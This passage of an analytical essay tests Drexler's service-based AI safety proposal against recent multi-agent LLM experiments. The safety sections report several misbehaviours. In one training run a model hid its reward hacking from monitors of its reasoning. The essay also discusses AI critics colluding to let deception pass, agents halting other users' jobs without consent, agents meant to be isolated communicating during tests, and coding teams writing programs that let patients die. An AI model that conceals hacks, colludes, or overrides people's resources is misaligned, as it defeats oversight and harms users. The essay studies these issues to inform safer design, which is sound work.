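Kim and colleagues also found that teams seldom help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is approximate, since decentralised teams improved slightly on a single agent that completed 62.9% of office tasks. If the pattern holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, as Brown predicted for other hand-built structures. But as models improve, people will give them harder tasks, on which single agents will again fail more than half the time.

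Two of the six tests used only 20 tasks each, so their individual scores could be off by 20 points. The budgets were also not fully equal. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams apparently used many more tokens outside the reasoning budget. This makes the teams' losses stronger evidence against them and their gains in finance weaker evidence for them.

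In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) studied questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a film based on a certain novel was born. The main multi-agent team they tested divided each question into steps, gave each step to a different agent with an equal share of the thinking budget, and passed the results along as text. They use the data processing inequality to explain why such teams do worse. Each message, like the transcript in a speech cascade, can leave out something that a later step needs.

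With a budget of 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 37.6% for the team that worked in sequence and 38.0% for agents that debated. With only 100 tokens, debating agents scored 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but the models hardly reasoned. Google's most capable model in the study also did better in some teams than alone at 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela caution that Google's software did not enforce the limit precisely, and that teams produced more visible reasoning than single agents under the same nominal budget.

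The theoretical argument depends on a single agent making full use of the text it is given, but language models often overlook details in long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up as texts become longer or more cluttered. The argument also depends on all the information in the team's messages coming from a text that the single agent has. A team whose members search the web can bring in information that a single agent never had time to find.

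### What a larger budget buys

Teams are most attractive for web research. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 product in which a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search at the same time. The lead agent used Claude Opus 4 and the subagents used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

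Anthropic's teams of agents typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. A single agent used about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

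A single agent could not always have used the extra tokens well, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). If researching a company takes 20,000 tokens and the window holds 200,000, one agent can hold the material for ten companies before discarding any. Six subagents can together cover 60 companies and each send back a short list. Larger windows reduce this advantage, but they don't remove it if models still overlook details in long texts.

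Anthropic also found that delegation needed a lot of human guidance. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent investigated the car industry's shortage in 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supplies. Engineers responded with written rules, such as one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, but more than ten subagents for complex research. They advised against using teams for tasks where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend closely on each other. Most programming falls into this category, and Ngo's essay has both features.

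### Copies of one model

The agents in most of these teams are copies of one foundation model, or larger and smaller models from the same family. They differ mainly in their instructions, their tools and the text they have read, so an agent that checks a report's facts could usually have written the report instead.

While such an agent works on its assigned task within a budget, it fits Drexler's definition of a service. But the team's broad ability doesn't come from combining narrow parts, because every member already has it. These teams are closer to the collective AGI that Ngo described in 2020, whose members are all generalists and can exchange roles. Their success shows that it can be useful to divide up the reading and to work in parallel, but not that specialised services could together match a general model, which is the claim that distinguishes CAIS. Their failure at Minecraft is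 only weak evidence against CAIS, because the agents had no special skills to offset the drawbacks of dividing the work.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. All the models were general-purpose, so the experiment tested differences in strength more than specialisation.

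In all three model families, centralised mixed teams did better with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. Among Anthropic's models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for teams of only strong agents. An orchestrator may therefore not need to be the most capable part of the system, which is relevant to Ngo's doubt that it could remain bounded. However, the evidence comes from one kind of task, and even the weak orchestrators were general language models.

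A direct test of CAIS would compare separately trained specialists with one general model on tasks that none of them had trained for, using the same total computation for training and use. In the meantime, developers can choose a design for each task. Hyland and colleagues propose systems that choose between a single agent, a centralised team and other arrangements, as well as choosing the model. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best of their five designs for 87% of the combinations they had held back. It was much less reliable at predicting success rates on new kinds of tasks, where help with choosing a design would be most useful.

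### Training an orchestrator to delegate

People wrote the rules for delegation in Anthropic's system, while Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found no other public industrial system whose developers had disclosed this kind of training.

The orchestrator can do a step itself or create subagents, assign them tasks and wait for the results. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents across 1,500 steps, and people do not define the subagents' roles in advance. The Decoder gives "physics researcher" and "fact-checker" as examples of these roles. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* describes how the model learned to create one subagent per subject area when asked for the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 areas.

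Moonshot found that rewarding only good final results was not enough, because the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything itself. It therefore used this reward:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × subagents created + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished.

The second term encourages delegation. By itself it would also reward the orchestrator for creating many useless subagents, so the third term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that the reward eventually depended only on the quality of the result. The extra terms helped the orchestrator discover delegation but did not permanently require it.

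Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps. When several tasks run at the same time, only the steps in the longest one count as critical. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign three tasks, the subagents need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to combine the results. The total is 54 steps, but the number of critical steps is 1 + 30 + 1, or 32. Splitting the longest task into two parallel tasks of 15 steps each reduces the critical steps to 17 without changing the total. The limit therefore rewards dividing work in ways that save time, even if they don't reduce computation.

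| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, which requires collecting many items | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large, divisible tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But on BrowseComp, better context management achieved most of the improvement without any subagents. A single agent scored 74.9 when it cleared its accumulated context whenever the window filled up. The team scored 3.5 points higher, and the limit on critical steps allowed it to use more total computation.

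Running more subagents at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators and reports that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time by working in parallel. Subagents that repeat each other's work or wait for each other add to the count without speeding up the task.

Moonshot chose to train only the orchestrator rather than the whole team end to end. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. *Kimi K2.5* attributes this choice to unstable training and the difficulty of assigning credit. For example, if one of 100 subagents misreads a page and the final answer is wrong, a shared penalty would also discourage the 99 that did their work well. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports as information from the outside world and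 learn which assignments produce useful ones.

The resulting system is modular in some parts and integrated in others. The team is modular while it works, because each subagent has its own task and memory and sends the orchestrator only the relevant results. People designed this interface, but training taught the orchestrator which jobs to create, and it creates new ones for each request. Each agent runs on a general network trained on text and images together, and the network's internal divisions do not correspond to jobs such as "fact-checker". Moonshot compared the trained team with a single agent, not with a team whose roles people had written, so its scores do not show whether training divides work better than people do, as premise 2 implies.

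The interface doesn't require the subagents to be copies. Developers could replace some of them with cheaper specialists and train the orchestrator to use them, which would bring the system closer to CAIS. Replacing the orchestrator would be harder because it has to understand every kind of request well enough to divide it. In Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator is a general model with about a trillion parameters.

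## What the evidence means for the safety of service-based designs

A general model may make a good orchestrator, but its scores do not show whether people can control the system it directs. Two designs can perform equally well and differ greatly in how much harm they could do before anyone noticed. The safety case for CAIS has to rest on specific features of the design, and Drexler derived four main ones from dividing work among components:

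- People know what task each service performs.
- People decide what information and resources cross each boundary.
- People can test a component separately, in many settings, before they build it into a larger system.
- Diverse components can propose, criticise and monitor, so people do not have to trust any single one.

Shah doubted that these features would survive integration, telling Drexler in 2019 that as developers connect services more closely, it becomes harder to work out what information a service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour. Eventually too little modularity remains for the safety measures to work. Drexler had already accepted in his report that deep learning produces opaque components and may always do so, but he argued that people could still understand the whole system if they controlled each component's inputs, its training objective and the messages it exchanged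 with others.

### Known tasks and restricted information

A component cannot pass on information that it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Drexler considered this a fundamental limit at any level of intelligence. He also expected components to lack abilities far from their tasks, so a vision system, for example, would not be able to prove theorems. Pressure for efficiency would strengthen this limit, because unused abilities use computation. He wrote that optimised components would have no spare time to think about world domination.

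Foundation models weaken both arguments. Restricting a component's inputs withholds only information that was also missing from its training. A service adapted from a language model can draw on a lot of chemistry and law from its training, whatever its inputs. Boundaries can still keep it from accessing a hospital's records, which were not in its training data. The service usually also keeps many abilities that its task does not require.

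Drexler anticipated part of this problem. He argued that a translation system's broad knowledge of the world is safe because the system only turns one text into another. This argument is reasonable for a service whose output goes to a human reader, but less reassuring for a general model that can run code and send messages, if little more than a written instruction keeps the model on its task.

Joint training adds a further difficulty. Drexler predicted that a component trained with access to an efficient outside resource would not develop the resource's ability itself, so people could tell when the system was using that ability by watching the resource. But in experiments by Cao and colleagues, jointly trained models took over work meant for other components. These systems did not fully meet Drexler's conditions, because training rewarded only correct answers, not efficiency, and one component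 was too weak to be very useful as a resource. Still, developers who want components to keep their roles apparently have to make that part of the training objective.

People can also watch which services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. A request for help making a neurotoxin that could be delivered in food would raise an alarm, even if no one understood how the services worked internally. This safeguard depends on the dangerous knowledge being held in a separate service, because a general model that already had the knowledge would not need to make the request.

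### Readable and opaque interfaces

Yu and colleagues trained one team to communicate in vectors, and it did much better on mathematics problems than a team that used text. Results like this give developers a reason to choose messages that people cannot read. Drexler suggested training another network to extract a particular kind of information from such messages. For example, if that network can reconstruct a picture from a vector, the vector contains information about the picture. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the network may not be good enough to find it. People also have to know what information to look for. Drexler limited the method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to prevent people from reading them.

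Training can also make plain text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

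If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, had become 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

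This was a single small run, and the text was one model's reasoning rather than messages between services. Still, the same pressure could easily arise in a system of services. In Drexler's open agency model, planners must describe their plans in a form that other components can act on, and he considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. Suppose that of 100 plans, 90 are sound, 8 have a flaw that the explanation reveals, and 2 have a flaw that the explanation conceals. Critics who read the explanations reject the 8, which leaves 2 bad plans among 92.

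The critics have helped so far, but if developers then train the planner to avoid rejection, they reward it for concealing flaws as much as for planning well. Developers could avoid this by keeping the critics' verdicts out of the planner's training, but would lose useful feedback. End-to-end training of the whole agency would create the same pressure to conceal flaws, even if every message remained in English.

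Drexler is therefore right, in his reply to Shah, that opaque components can form an understandable system, but only if the messages between them remain informative after training. Shah's worry about vectors also applies to text, because a readable message can still omit what matters.

### Safe components in unsafe teams

Testing components separately has predicted their skills in a combined model fairly well. The experts that Morrison and colleagues trained scored nearly the same in their specialities after joining a larger model. Drexler hoped that separate testing would help with safety too, partly because a predictor of human preferences is easier to assess when it is not part of an agent with its own goals and possible reasons to deceive.

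A team can behave less safely than its members even without joint training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on the same task. Every agent in a team was a copy of the same Anthropic model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would cover treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how to balance safety against cost.

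With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither testing the model alone nor testing a team on the other task would have predicted how its teams behaved.

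Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, they then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, before and after accounting for these three behaviours:

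| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (points) | Extra cases after accounting for the three behaviours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The language model that identified them from the agents' records had each run's outcome in its input, which may have influenced its judgements. The explanation also worked less well for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

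These results don't support Shah's argument that integration erodes safety, since in this case dividing the work caused the problem. They also suggest that testing components separately isn't enough. Drexler called for testing whole systems as well, and recognised that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected ways.

The most reliable remedy was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, which partly reversed the division of labour. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the task, seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious within their own parts. A designer of services could adopt the document without weakening any boundary between services, but giving one component authority over everything would bring back some of the concentration of power that CAIS is meant to avoid. Srinivasan and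 colleagues did not test a lead that could inspect everything and block a release but could not change the other agents' work.

### Diverse checks and collusion

Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents review each other's work, with separate agents, the coders or the manager as reviewers. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. But the reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code, so the experiment did not test the kind of checking that Drexler had in mind.

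Drexler was answering the objection that advanced AI systems would collude to deceive the people who used them to check each other. He argued that collusion becomes harder to sustain as the number of systems grows, especially if a single honest one can expose the rest. It is also harder if the systems have different histories, knowledge and objectives, and if each judges one answer without remembering earlier cases or seeing what the others do. Developers would often choose such arrangements anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

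Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of going along with a deception, and the deception fails if even one refuses. With ten independent critics, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and with 30, about 4%. If the critics are copies that always decide alike, it succeeds 90% of the time, however many there are.

In 2019 Drexler could assume that developers would naturally produce diverse systems, but foundation models give them an economic reason to use copies of the same model. These copies share a training history and are likely to react alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a traffic experiment in which agents that had received the same warning kept avoiding the better route. It attributes this to the combination of similar models and shared information.

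Giving copies different information may restore some of the missing diversity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared services with limited capacity. With two of the models, groups used the services better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Both experiments measured efficiency, so although they show that copies tend to act alike, they don't show that copies would collude or that different inputs would make them better critics.

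Joint training could weaken these checks further. If developers train a planner and its critics on one final reward, the critics no longer have an objective that opposes the planner's. Training then rewards every component for letting through flaws that users can't detect. Drexler's argument also depends on developers being able to control which components communicate, but in 2026 some agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with each other during tests.

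### Agents with different goals

Different objectives make collusion harder, but they can also make cooperation harder. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied groups of people who shared a limited resource. They compared a coordinator, which is one agent acting for everyone, with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models. The table shows how close two of the models came to the best possible result, or how often they succeeded in the clinic:

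| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic patients whose details arrive over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The agents in these teams could communicate. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

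These figures mostly measure performance, but some of the agents' behaviour bears directly on safety. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so training a team on its total score might reinforce the interference. Among the personal assistants, Claude teams made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. Claude models judged both consent and unsupported claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgements against human ones.

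Some of the failures occurred at an interface, and a designed rule fixed many of them. In the assistants' setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but it had that message in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73.1% met the request with the check and 45.5% without it. Putting one agent in charge of the order made almost no difference. The check's success supports Drexler's view that people can improve a system by controlling its boundaries, even if they do not understand its components.

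### Who pays for modularity

Competition would rule out modular designs only if they lost too much performance, and the loss varies widely. Morrison and colleagues lost little by training experts separately, but Cao and colleagues lost most of their gains from joint training when they enforced roles. Modularity seems to reduce performance least where each component can do its work without taking over another's.

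Some safeguards also improve performance, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt them. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

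Drexler argued that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can set objectives and monitor results without taking part in each step. He expected applications that act on the world to need more human involvement, and regarded guiding them towards what people want as part of making a useful product. Google's experience suggests that oversight can limit performance even when it doesn't delay the work. Monitoring works only while the text that people monitor stays informative, so developers may have to forgo training that would improve scores.

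A firm that pays this cost may not receive the benefit. In the sepsis task, each time the program discharges a patient with the disease, the hospital saves $3,500 and the patient dies. A developer choosing an architecture can face the same problem. Suppose an integrated system would earn a firm €10 million a year more than a modular one, but has a 3% yearly chance of causing €1 billion in damage, compared with 1% for the modular system. The modular design prevents €20 million of expected damage a year, twice what it costs. But if the firm has to pay for only a tenth of any damage, the modular design saves it only €2 million a year, so it will prefer the integrated one. The firm would gain from choosing the modular design only if it had to pay for more than half of the damage.

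Liability, insurance, regulation and customers who demand evidence of safety can all shift the cost in this way. Waymo pays for a separate layer that checks every path its jointly trained driver proposes. A driving company has a strong incentive to do this because its accidents are visible and people can usually trace them to the car. The incentive is weaker when a system's harms are spread across many people or are hard to trace.

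Drexler did not expect the advantages of services to be enough by themselves. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought services able to develop new AI would make AGI easier to build. Because many people want to build AGI, he thought someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then AI services would have helped people make the world more secure and solve more of the problem of controlling such agents.
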